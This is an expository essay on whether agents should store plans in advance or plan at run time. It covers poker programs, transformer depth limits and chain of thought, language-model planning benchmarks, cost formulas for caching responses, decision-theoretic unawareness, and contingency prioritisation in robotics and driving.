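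Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm first simplified the game by grouping similar hands together and allowing only certain bet sizes. The program then computed a strategy for this smaller game in advance, and they called this strategy the blueprint.

Libratus followed the blueprint for the first two of the four betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand while it was playing. It couldn't treat the rest of the hand as a new game, as a chess program would, because the right strategy depends on what cards each player might hold, and that depends on how they would have played other cards. So Libratus used the blueprint to estimate how much the opponent could have expected to win with each possible set of cards, and looked for a strategy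 that gave the opponent no chance to do better than that.

Libratus also computed a new solution whenever the opponent bet an amount that the simplified game didn't include. Earlier programs had rounded such a bet to the nearest one they had stored, which a skilled opponent could exploit. Each night, Libratus added to its blueprint by computing responses to some of the missing bet sizes that its opponents had used most.

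*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that played six-player poker. A 64-core server computed its blueprint in eight days. Pluribus relied on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round, and afterwards searched ahead only part of the way to the end of the hand. Where the search stopped, it let each player choose among four strategies for continuing: the blueprint itself, or versions of it that favoured folding, calling or raising. This stopped Pluribus from choosing a strategy that worked only if the other players never adapted. It beat professionals over 10,000 hands.

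Neither match shows how much the run-time part contributed. Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos had tested this separately in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Their program lost to two earlier champion programs when it used only the blueprint, but beat both when it also solved parts of the game during play, on an ordinary four-core processor. Later systems relied less on expert-designed simplifications but still searched. ReBeL, from 2020, learned a value network for poker through self-play and used it to search both in training and in play.

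### What a fixed number of layers can compute

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single pass through a network to fall short on some problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within a layer it can do a great many calculations, but it does them in parallel, so the length of any chain of dependent steps is limited by the number of layers. Some evidence of this appears in the chess experiments. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with about the same number of parameters and different depths. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers, 79.5 per cent with eight and 81.3 per cent with sixteen, and it stopped improving after that. (Four layers did worse than two, so the pattern isn't entirely regular.)

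William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reproduce a transformer's single pass if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. The circuit's gates are slightly more powerful than Ginsberg's, since one gate can test whether at least a given number of its many inputs are on.

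Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that such circuits can't solve some quite easy problems. Suppose somebody shuffles five different cups a thousand times and asks for the final order. A person can find it by updating the order after every shuffle. A circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but this takes more rounds as the number of shuffles grows. If the theorists are right, no fixed depth is enough for every number of shuffles.

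Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. A language model can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle and read it before the next, so each pass handles only one shuffle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under certain technical assumptions, transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Logarithmically many steps add little to what transformers can solve.

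Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a version closer to Ginsberg's terms in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. It can write the output of one gate at each step and look up earlier outputs when a later gate takes them as input.

This helps with problems that have a short description but need a long computation. It does not help with the typical functions in Ginsberg's count, which would need exponentially many steps and an equally large description of the circuit to follow. Like the satisfiability proof, the theorems concern growth with problem size, so they put no limit on a network for an ordinary chessboard, whose size is fixed.

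### Language models on planning problems

A language model that answers immediately is using something like an approximate universal plan, with the problem statement as the situation. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, often thousands of words of it. (The contrast isn't absolute. A model that writes out a long plan without preparation still makes one pass for each piece of the answer and can read what it has written.)

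Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested recent language models on classical planning. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The blocks-world problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than a thousand steps. The models received formal descriptions of the actions, the starting state and the goal, and could not use other software. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

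In a second set of problems, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This does not affect a conventional planner, but it removes hints, such as the word "truck", that a language model could use.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
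| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 answers without extended reasoning, while GPT-5 and the other models below it in the table reason first. The jump from 20 to 205 fits the idea that thinking at run time helps, and Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning is the likely cause. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more intermediate text for the problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of words), but still solved slightly fewer of them.

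Results also differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners also used far less computation, typically taking seconds on a single processor core.

In its written output for the blocks world, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, much like the two-rule plan for "fruitcake". At run time it was largely applying a known procedure to hundreds of blocks, with little searching. Ginsberg's contrast between looking up an action and working one out doesn't fit this case very well, because the model already had the general method and needed the time to apply it.

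Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a more controlled comparison in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from. The tasks were four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a blocks world, that can be made gradually harder. On the easiest versions, answering directly worked as well as reasoning or better, and used far less text. Reasoning was clearly better on harder versions, but both approaches failed completely on the hardest.

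The complete failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and the longest Tower of Hanoi answers reached the output limit. Later models have also gone well beyond the point where the earlier ones failed. GPT-5 produced a correct 1,729-step plan for one of the problems of Corrêa and colleagues. The finding about easy problems doesn't depend on these disputed cases.

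Language models' success at planning problems hasn't carried over to every task where looking ahead helps. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

### When more thinking makes things worse

Ginsberg's criterion is whether extra effort can improve performance, but extra effort can also reduce it. Dana Nau, who also worked on the blocks-world complexity results, found this in game-playing programs. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) examines games in which a program that searches deeper chooses worse moves. A program that can't search to the end of the game must estimate the value of the positions where it stops. Each estimate may be slightly wrong, and a program that always picks the highest will tend to pick ones that are too high. Searching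 deeper can compound these errors faster than it adds information.

Chess programs don't normally have this problem. Nau found that it tends to disappear when positions reached from the same position have similar values. They usually do in chess, where a winning player mostly stays in winning positions after any sensible move. This bears on Ginsberg's point about neighbouring positions, since the best move may change abruptly from one to the next while the chances of winning change only gradually. This gradual change helps both a network that learns evaluations and a search that relies on them.

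In language models, the extra text can itself cause errors. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles the reasoning models often reached the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one type, the model has to say how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and an irrelevant detail about the probability that the apple is of a certain variety. The Claude models they tested became more distracted by the irrelevant detail as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction better but were more likely to reuse the solution to a familiar problem that the question resembled. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so the results don't indicate how common they are in ordinary use.

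## Why deciding in an unanticipated case is the costly part

An agent whose stored plan has gaps must work out what to do when a situation has no entry, though extra thinking doesn't always help. Ginsberg thought this work probably accounted for most of the effort of choosing actions. The only result he cited on the efficiency of stored plans came from Schoppers, whose decision trees cut the time needed to find the right entry by about 30 per cent, which Ginsberg didn't consider a large saving.

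### Lookup time and planning time

He gave no measurements, but a simple formula shows when he would be right. Suppose the agent always looks for a stored action first and calls a planner if it doesn't find one. The average time per decision is then:

expected time = L + u × D

L is the time a lookup takes, u is the share of situations with no stored action, and D is the time the planner takes. In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues report that the part of their robots' control software that retrieves routine procedures has a cycle time of roughly tenths of a second, while the planner's is roughly seconds to tens of seconds. The table assumes 0.1 seconds for a lookup and 10 seconds for planning.

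| Situations without an entry | Average time | With lookup 30 per cent faster | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 10.1 s | 10.07 s | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 s | 1.07 s | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 s | 0.17 s | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 s | 0.08 s | 27% |

If one situation in ten has no entry, planning takes up one second of the 1.1-second average. Halving the number of gaps would save half a second, about seventeen times as much as the faster lookup. Lookup and planning take equal time on average when u = L/D, here one gap in every hundred situations. With fewer gaps than that, lookup takes more time than planning, and Schoppers's 30 per cent reduction in lookup time starts to matter.

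Ginsberg's claim was about deciding what to do in "an arbitrary situation". If every possible situation counts equally, he is right, because a cache for a large domain covers almost none of them. But an agent in ordinary use meets some situations far more often than others. Whether he is right about that agent depends on how well its designer predicted which situations it would meet.

### Infeasible or superfluous

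One can turn Ginsberg's objection into a dilemma for universal plans. An agent that does no thinking at run time would need a plan too big to store, while an agent that does think at run time doesn't need the plan, because it can work out its actions anyway.

The formula lets us test the second half. An agent that plans from scratch every time takes D for each decision. If the cache covers a share c of the situations the agent meets, the average is L + (1 − c) × D, which is less than D whenever c is greater than L/D. With the figures above, the cache saves time as soon as it covers more than one situation in a hundred. If it covers nine in ten, the average falls from 10 seconds to 1.1. A store of plans can therefore be very useful even though the agent could do without it, and Schoppers was defending this use of storage space to reduce average decision time. Ginsberg's claim that uncovered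 situations take up most of the time also holds, since planning for the uncovered tenth accounts for about 91 per cent of the 1.1 seconds.

A cache saves less time if the situations it doesn't cover are also the hard ones, which seems likely when a designer covers the routine cases first. Suppose planning takes 2 seconds in each of nine routine cases and 82 seconds in the tenth. The average without a cache is 10 seconds, and caching the routine cases only reduces it to 8.3 seconds.

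An average can also hide missed deadlines. In an uncovered situation the agent takes 10.1 seconds, slightly longer than it would with no cache. If it has two seconds to get out of the way of a car, its quick responses on other occasions don't help. In *Planning in an Open World*, Marks, Hammond and Converse (1989) call a related difficulty the planning/execution crowding problem. When an agent starts planning, it may have enough time to carry out a series of actions, but too little left once it has found them.

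Stored plans can also reduce the work of deciding in cases they don't cover. Marks and colleagues describe case-based planning, in which the agent finds an old plan for a similar problem and repairs the parts that don't fit. They think pure case-based planning works best where the agent can tolerate some failures. An agent can also add to its stored plans. Elsaesser and Slack (1993), in *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, proposed that a robot should save routes it has planned, so that it would work out the way to the mess hall only once. Saving routes reduces u over time, but only for situations that recur.

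### What the baby example requires

In Ginsberg's example, a baby keeps moving the first block while somebody fetches the second. Even this single uncovered case can take a lot of thought, because there are several possible responses. Ginsberg considered carrying both blocks at once, locking the baby in the bathroom, or taking the second block to the target first and hoping that the baby left it alone.

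These ideas depend on facts that have little to do with how the blocks are arranged. A robot can carry both blocks at once only if its gripper can hold two. Delivering the second block first may or may not help, depending on whether the baby wants a particular block or goes for whatever is standing at the target. Shutting the baby in the bathroom requires a bathroom that is nearby and has a door that locks, and the baby's parents may object.

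To store the right response, a designer would have to include all these facts in the description of the situation, and put "lock the baby in the bathroom" on the list of actions. The robot would also have to remember how often the baby had interfered, because putting the block back is reasonable the first time.

A planner needs the same facts. If the robot's model of the world contains no bathroom, the robot won't find that solution however long it searches. Ginsberg accepted that planning programs would probably have the same difficulties as people in complex and unexpected situations. The advantage of planning at run time is that the robot has to deal with only one baby in one house. It can check for a bathroom when the question comes up, while a designer planning ahead would need responses for houses with and without one, combined with everything else that might matter.

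### Omitted on purpose or never imagined

If a designer left the baby out of the plan because she thought such interference was too rare to prepare for, she can still estimate how often it happens, include it in u, and store a call to the planner. But if she never thought of it, she can do none of these things, and her estimate of u will be too low by an unknown amount.

The philosopher John Pollock argued in *Planning Agents* that plans fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete than because they are false. His plan for feeding his cat is to open a can, put the food in a bowl and put the bowl in front of the cat. This won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and one could extend the list indefinitely. The effects of an action are just as open-ended. Feeding the cat makes it slightly heavier, which matters only in unusual cases,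 such as when the cat is balancing on a board that is about to break. A designer could allow for any one of these possibilities, but Pollock argued that the designer couldn't know which ones matter without already knowing how the agent would solve the problem. He concluded that the agent should do this reasoning itself while it plans, and consider only the questions that its planning raises.

Leonard Savage had faced the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out what became the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who took the first literally would choose a single policy for the rest of their life, with a response to everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do it, even for a picnic or a game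 of chess. (Ginsberg used the same proverb differently. By "look" he meant only reading the sensors, and he wanted agents "to look, to think, and only then to leap".)

Savage built his theory on the proverb "look before you leap". In his view, people who cross a bridge when they come to it limit their attention to a small world, in which they can look before they leap. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts have six possible outcomes, which the cook can easily compare. This small world leaves out other possibilities, such as the telephone ringing or a guest being allergic to eggs. Savage said he couldn't give rules for choosing a small world, and he suspected that it was a matter of judgement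 and experience.

A stored plan can therefore be complete for its small world and still leave the agent without a sensible response when something happens outside it. Economists later studied this condition as "unawareness". Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that the usual model, which starts from a list of all possible states, can't represent it. They assumed that an agent unaware of an event doesn't know that the event has occurred, and doesn't know that it doesn't know. They also assumed that such an agent is unaware of its own unawareness, and that an agent can never know it is unaware of a particular event.

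In the usual models, agents are never unaware of anything. To prove this, let F be the agent's unawareness of E. The agent doesn't know F in any state. Agents in these models know whatever is true in every state, so the agent knows that it doesn't know F. But if it were unaware of E, it would also be unaware of F, and so it wouldn't know that it doesn't know F, which is a contradiction. The definition of a universal plan starts from a complete set of situations S, so it leaves out the cases that nobody has thought of.

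In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how an agent should revise its beliefs when it discovers a new possibility. The agent moves some probability from the old possibilities to the new one, but keeps the old ones in the same proportion to each other. If the cook thought the sixth egg was 90 per cent likely to be good and 10 per cent likely to be rotten, and now gives a 10 per cent chance to its being hard-boiled, the other two become 81 and 9 per cent. Anna Mahtani has since objected that some discoveries should change the proportions too, as have Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and it applies only after the discovery, so it can't help a designer prepare a response beforehand.

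### Why the agent needn't find the best plan

Deciding what to do in an unanticipated case would take even more work if the agent had to find the best possible plan. Pollock argued in *Against Optimality* that for plans of limited scope there usually isn't one.

Decision theory evaluates an action by its expected value, the average value of its outcomes weighted by probability. Pollock first argued that agents have to evaluate plans instead of single actions. Suppose a robot must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once risks damaging the springs, but may be worth more than a single trip with one metal. If the robot has time, however, it should make two trips, an option it will find only by comparing combinations of actions.

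But a plan can always be extended with another errand. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices, and office 1 is slightly better because it is nearer. The plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" is still better than "deliver to office 1" alone. It is worse than "deliver to office 1, then recharge", which is worse than some longer plan that starts with office 2. For any plan the robot considers, there will normally be a better competing plan that adds another useful errand, so a robot that adopted only the best plan would have nothing to adopt. A theorist cannot simply forbid adding unrelated errands, because the two trips with the gold and the silver are also a combination of unrelated errands.

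Pollock defines a universal plan as one that covers the rest of the agent's existence. Nobody can add anything to such a plan, so one of them might be the best. But an agent that takes account of only 300 yes-or-no properties can distinguish 2^300 situations, or about 10^90, and he thought no real agent could find the best action for each. This count has the same weakness as Ginsberg's, because a few general rules might cover all the situations. Pollock called that reply "preposterous" for an agent in the real world, but he gave no further argument against it.

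One of Pollock's examples is more persuasive. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each press costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but has only a one-in-ten chance with a greasy one, and half the blocks are likely to be greasy. The player gets 300 presses and can pay $1 between presses to look at the table. People quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. The first press of a button has a 55 per cent chance of removing the block, so it is worth $53 on average, while a second press of the same button is worth only $2.50. A complete policy would have to cover more than 301^300 states of knowledge, or about 10^744. Nearly all of these arise only if the player departs from the simple plan, so nobody needs to plan for them. When Pollock surveyed the existing decision-theoretic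 planners, he found that none could solve the problem and most couldn't represent it.

Instead of a universal plan, Pollock's agent has a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Thirty plans with ten steps each give a master plan of 300 prescriptions. It prescribes nothing for situations that none of the thirty plans mentions. When the agent thinks of something new to do, it has to consider how the new plan would affect the old ones and whether the combination is worth more than the existing master plan.

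In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) raised the objection that a theory of rationality should describe ideal agents with unlimited memory and computing power. An ideal agent might be able to use a universal plan. But more computing power wouldn't help the office robot find the best plan of limited scope, because there isn't one. So an agent in a situation its plan doesn't cover can stop thinking once it has found a worthwhile improvement to its master plan.

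### Noticing that the stored answer is wrong

An agent can't start thinking about an uncovered case until it notices that it is in one. Nilsson handled this by labeling such situations "plan" in his action nets, the circuits in which he stored plans, and Ginsberg thought such explicit labels were the only effective method.

But an agent can treat the absence of a matching entry as a signal, so it doesn't need a label for every gap. The robot software that Elsaesser and Slack describe has a library of routines, each with the conditions in which it applies. The robot opens an unlocked door by the handle and pounds a locked one with a sledgehammer until it gives way. If no routine fits the task, the software reports a failure, which can go to a planner.

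Neither method works for the baby. After she has moved the block, the sensors report a perfectly ordinary arrangement, for which the plan has an entry. The lookup succeeds, so the formula counts the case as covered, and the robot goes on putting the block back. A fuller formula needs another term:

expected cost = L + u × D + w × C

Here w is the share of situations in which the agent follows a bad entry without noticing, and C is the time lost to each such mistake. If one decision in a thousand is such a mistake and each wastes an hour, mistakes add 3.6 seconds to the average decision. That is more than three times the 1.1 seconds for lookup and planning when one situation in ten has no entry.

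An agent can reduce w by checking whether its actions have the effects it expected. Elsaesser and Slack's planner, AP, keeps the sequence of states it predicted while planning. During execution, a monitor compares these states with what the robot observes and works out how any difference affects later steps. If somebody has locked a door that the robot will need in ten minutes, the monitor can predict the failure before the robot reaches the door. The planner then tries to remove only the steps that depend on the failed one and to achieve the same subgoal another way. The monitor also skips steps that events have made unnecessary.

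Monitoring catches some cases that no designer imagined, because the agent can notice that the door is locked without knowing why. But the agent must have expected something definite. A monitor that checked each step separately would not detect the baby's interference, because the robot succeeds in putting the block back every time. To notice the problem, the robot needs an expectation about the whole task, such as having both blocks in place within five minutes. Bonasso and colleagues' software can end a routine when a time limit expires, which would at least stop the cycle.

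Even a good monitor may detect the problem only after the agent has taken an irreversible wrong action. The agent can then learn from the failed prediction but can't undo the damage. AP therefore also checks beforehand how a person or another agent might interfere with the plan. For example, if a door has to stay open during a repair, AP can add a step in which the robot puts up a notice asking people not to close it.

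### Passing unresolved cases to a planner

By the early 1990s, several robotics groups had combined stored reactions with a planner. Bonasso and colleagues, who thought it impractical to prepare plans for every situation, called their version 3T, for its three tiers. The first tier is a set of skills, which are routines such as avoiding obstacles or tracking a colour that run in cycles of milliseconds. The second, the sequencer, selects which skills to switch on, using a library of procedures for common tasks. The third, the planner, sets the order of tasks and allocates time and equipment. All three run at once, so the robot can keep avoiding obstacles while the planner works.

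Their simulated space-station robot shows how a problem moves up through the tiers. To attach the robot to a site, the sequencer uses magnets if the hull is ferrous and a gripper if it isn't. If an attachment point is broken, the sequencer picks another from a list. If the new point is also convenient for the next repair, the planner may then drop the move it had scheduled. If an arm fails, the sequencer uses a different arm, and the planner changes the assignments for later tasks. After more serious failures the planner abandons the site, and after enough of them it sends the robot back to its docking station.

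Chapman had expected little from such hybrids, which he thought "combine the worst features of both approaches". In his view, planning required so much computation and reactive systems were so short-sighted that even together they would be useless. He proposed a different use for plans, based on how people follow instructions. A competent person can manage most of an activity without guidance, so a plan needs to specify only what to do when the right course isn't clear. This is the opposite of a cache, which stores responses to routine cases and leaves the unclear ones to the planner.

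The robots show that "useless" was too strong, but they are weaker evidence for the planner than for the other two tiers, because neither robot used it. At the University of Chicago, a robot called Chip picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials and ran for several hours at a time. Another robot, at NASA's Johnson Space Center, searched for people in shirts of particular colours for thirty or forty minutes at a stretch, and recovered when its programmers showed it a colour and then hid it. Both robots managed with stored routines that had several methods for each task and a check on whether each method had worked.

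The planner was more useful where a failure affected later tasks. A robot at the MITRE Corporation navigated an office building and looked for another route when a corridor was blocked. If the detour would take too long, it abandoned the goal at once and returned to report the failure. Two people took a month to get a pair of real, remote-controlled robot arms to replace parts autonomously, using the same planner and procedures as in their space-station simulation. Bonasso and colleagues don't compare any of these robots with a version without one of the tiers, so we can't tell how much the planner contributed.

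### How often to reconsider

An agent that can call a planner must also decide when to interrupt what it is doing. Marks and colleagues built TRUCKER, a planner that dispatches simulated delivery trucks in Chicago while customers phone in new orders. A dispatcher who reacted only to the latest call and the trucks' current positions would keep redirecting them and deliver few parcels, but one who checked every way of combining routes after each call would never finish planning.

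David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off experimentally in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had designed for testing agents. Holes worth different numbers of points appear and disappear on the grid, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it earned divided by the points available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps it carried out before reconsidering.

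A "bold" agent in these experiments finished its current plan before making another, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. If each move takes one second and planning takes two, a bold agent needs 12 seconds to reach a hole ten steps away, and a cautious one needs 30. But the cautious agent will notice immediately if the hole disappears or a better one opens up, whereas the bold agent may walk all the way to a hole that is no longer there.

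When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better. Longer planning times shifted the advantage back towards bold agents. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as when the target hole disappeared or a nearer one appeared. These agents did better than agents that carried on regardless, since they could keep a plan until it was no longer sound.

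The results support checking for specific changes over replanning at fixed intervals, at least where checking takes little computation. But Tileworld is so simple that Kinny and Georgeff knew every kind of event that could occur in it, and could give their agents the right things to watch for. The agents often met changes they hadn't predicted, but all of these were of kinds that Kinny and Georgeff had anticipated.

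## Which contingencies are worth planning for in advance

Ginsberg exempted even vaguely likely contingencies from his criticism, but he didn't explain why preparing for them should be practical when preparing for everything is not. Counting gates gives a reason.

To store a response to one combination of readings, an agent with n yes-or-no sensors needs a circuit with n − 1 gates to check that every sensor has the right value, and about one more to merge the result with the other entries. Storing responses to k situations therefore takes about k × n gates. The size of the store depends on how many situations it covers, and the exponential count applies to a plan that covers all 2^n.

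How often an agent finds a stored response depends on how unevenly situations occur. An agent with forty sensors can meet 2^40 situations, or about 1.1 trillion. The table shows the share of occasions covered if the designer stores responses to the most common situations first. This illustration is not from a published source. In the middle row, the second most common situation occurs half as often as the most common, the third occurs one-third as often, and so on. In the last row, the second occurs one-quarter as often as the most common, the third one-ninth as often, and so on.

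| Frequency of a situation | Commonest thousand stored | Commonest million stored |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| proportional to 1/rank | 26% | 51% |
| proportional to 1/rank² | 99.94% | 99.99994% |

A thousand entries take about 40,000 gates and a million take 40 million, while a typical complete plan for forty sensors takes some 27 billion. If a lookup takes 0.1 seconds and planning takes 10, as before, then in the middle row a million entries reduce the average decision time to about 5 seconds. In the last row, a thousand entries reduce it to 0.106 seconds.

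The middle row favours preparation much less than it appears to, because each doubling of the store adds only about 2.4 percentage points of coverage. Covering 90 per cent of occasions would take some 65 billion entries. Storing the most common situations is worthwhile in both cases, but storing the somewhat likely ones one by one is practical only if frequencies fall steeply. Otherwise the designer needs rules that cover whole classes of situations, as Schoppers proposed.

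### What preparation has to save

Coverage counts every occasion equally, which is rarely right. Most drivers will never have a child run out in front of them, but they should still be ready to brake. Preparing for a contingency is worthwhile when

p × (R − P) > C

Here p is the probability of the contingency, R is the loss if the agent chooses its response at run time, and P is the loss if it has prepared one in advance. C measures the resources needed to prepare, store and retrieve that response.

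Suppose a road is closed on one trip in a hundred. A driver who has to find a detour on the spot loses twenty minutes, and one who has studied the map loses five. Studying the map therefore saves 0.15 minutes per trip on average. If studying takes five minutes, the expected savings equal that time after about 33 trips.

A contingency can be frequent or terrible and still not be worth planning for. If a meteorite is about to hit the car, the harm is just as great with a prepared response as without one. Storing a response can also burden the agent more than it seems, because each new entry may make the agent slower to find the others.

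### Four ways to treat a contingency

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deciding Whether to Plan to React*, Dabija (1993) accepted that a universal plan was infeasible in interesting domains. He took up the question Ginsberg had left of which contingencies an agent with limited time and memory should prepare for. He defined a contingency as any state that the plan neither brings about nor assumes, including welcome ones, such as a state that lets the agent skip some steps.

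His main example is a commuter driving to work, who can treat a contingency in four ways:

| Treatment | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional branch that leads all the way to the goal | the contingency is likely and needs a worked-out response | a red light, after which another route is faster |
| A prepared reaction | the contingency is less likely, but urgent and dangerous | a child runs into the road |
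| Replanning at run time | there is time to think | a traffic jam on a rarely used route |
| No response | the contingency does little harm, or nothing would help | a meteorite hits the car |

When a child runs into the road, the commuter's prepared reaction is to brake hard and steer right. This only makes the situation safe for long enough to plan again; it doesn't get the commuter to work. The car may end up in many different positions, and a conditional branch would need a continuation from each one. The reaction needs no continuations, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can still reach the goal afterwards.

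To decide which reactions to store, Dabija gave each contingency a criticality score based on four estimates from experts:

- t, the time pressure, which rises as the time available for a response falls
- c, the gravity of the consequences if the agent does nothing
- s, the gravity of the reaction's side-effects
- l, the likelihood of the contingency in the current situation

The experts rated the last three from 0 to 10. Without two factors that have very little weight in ordinary driving, the score is

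criticality = t^p × (c + m − s)^q × l^r × c^w

where m is a margin by which the side-effects may exceed the consequences. For what experts considered normal driving, the exponents fall in the order p, q, r, w, so time pressure counts most. The score is zero if even a prepared reaction would come too late, or if the side-effects exceed the consequences by more than the margin. It is sharply reduced if the agent has plenty of time to replan or the contingency is very unlikely.

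The side-effects of a reaction also affect whether it is worth planning in advance. A ball bouncing into the road leaves the driver as little time to react as a child does, and is slightly more likely. The reaction is the same in both cases and carries the same risk of hitting a pole or being hit from behind, but that risk is worth taking only for a child. Dabija therefore ranks the child first and the ball last in a list of thirteen driving contingencies. Even a radio that suddenly turns itself up ranks above the ball, because adjusting the volume is harmless.

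The score uses much the same quantities as the rule above but combines them differently. Under the rule, halving a contingency's likelihood halves the case for preparing for it. In Dabija's formula, the effect of halving the likelihood depends on an exponent chosen to match a style of behaviour. His score can therefore rank contingencies but can't show whether preparing for the next one is worthwhile, so the agent prepares for as many as it can.

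### Competition for response time

The agent works down the ranked list of contingencies and adds a reaction to one only if it could still respond in time to that contingency and to every one already included. If a contingency fails this test, the agent skips it and continues down the list. In Dabija's example, an agent might be able to include reactions to the child and to a car crossing its path, but not to a car stopping suddenly ahead or a cat in the road. It could still add a reaction to a traffic light turning red forty metres away, which allows more time.

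How many reactions fit depends on how the agent looks them up. Suppose each test takes 0.1 seconds and the most urgent contingency allows 0.3 seconds. In a balanced decision tree, every answer takes the same number of tests, so the tree can have only three levels and eight reactions. In a list, the agent tests for one contingency after another, so the urgent ones can go in the first three places and one that allows two seconds can go in the twentieth. If every contingency allowed half a second, however, the list would hold five reactions and the tree 32. Dabija writes that his experiments led him to see why trees can be worse than lists, although at first glance they seem never to be.

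The driving experiments used the thirteen contingencies with four models of how the agent stores its reactions. Dabija also changed the formula to imitate attitudes that the US Federal Aviation Administration had described in pilots. Lowering the limit on time pressure produces "resignation", in which the agent treats urgent contingencies as hopeless. Giving almost no weight to consequences and side-effects produces "invulnerability".

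One of his anaesthesia examples is a hernia operation on a patient with a history of heart disorder. Heart failure scores very high because it is likely and fatal, it leaves little time to respond, and the reaction has few side-effects. For intensive care, he varied the time limit above which the agent should normally leave a problem to replanning, setting it at two hours, thirty minutes and five minutes. He also compared two computers whose other work slowed their responses by factors of 1.166 and 1.02.

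Dabija reports that the method improved the agent's response time, reliability and use of resources. The experts could supply their estimates quickly because only the order and rough proportions mattered. The same experts also evaluated the system's performance, so their approval is good evidence that the formula reproduces their priorities but weaker evidence that those priorities prevent the most harm.

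An agent can also watch for a contingency without storing a response to it. Dabija's agent does this when a contingency is critical enough but there is no room to store the reaction. The chess program in *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, by Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, similarly stores rules for recognising that a piece is under attack, because it can't work out the details of a defence until it has identified the attack.

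Recognition rules help only if the program applies them in the right place. In one game, the opponent advanced a pawn, which opened a line from a bishop to the program's rook. The program had a rule that would have detected the threat but didn't apply it to that part of the board, so it took the pawn and lost the rook.

### Choosing where a plan should branch

Some planners do not choose which contingencies to plan for. *Planning for Contingencies* describes one such planner, Cassandra, which aims to produce plans that work whichever contingency arises. The paper leaves open whether a particular outcome is worth planning for.

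Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994), in *Just-In-Case Scheduling*, chose branches by probability. They worked on schedules for telescopes that run unattended all night. Each observation has to start within a set interval. Before taking a reading, the telescope has to find and centre the star, and nobody can predict exactly how long that will take, so errors in the estimated durations add up. If the telescope finishes one observation outside the start interval for the next, the schedule breaks, and observing time is lost while the scheduler produces a new one.

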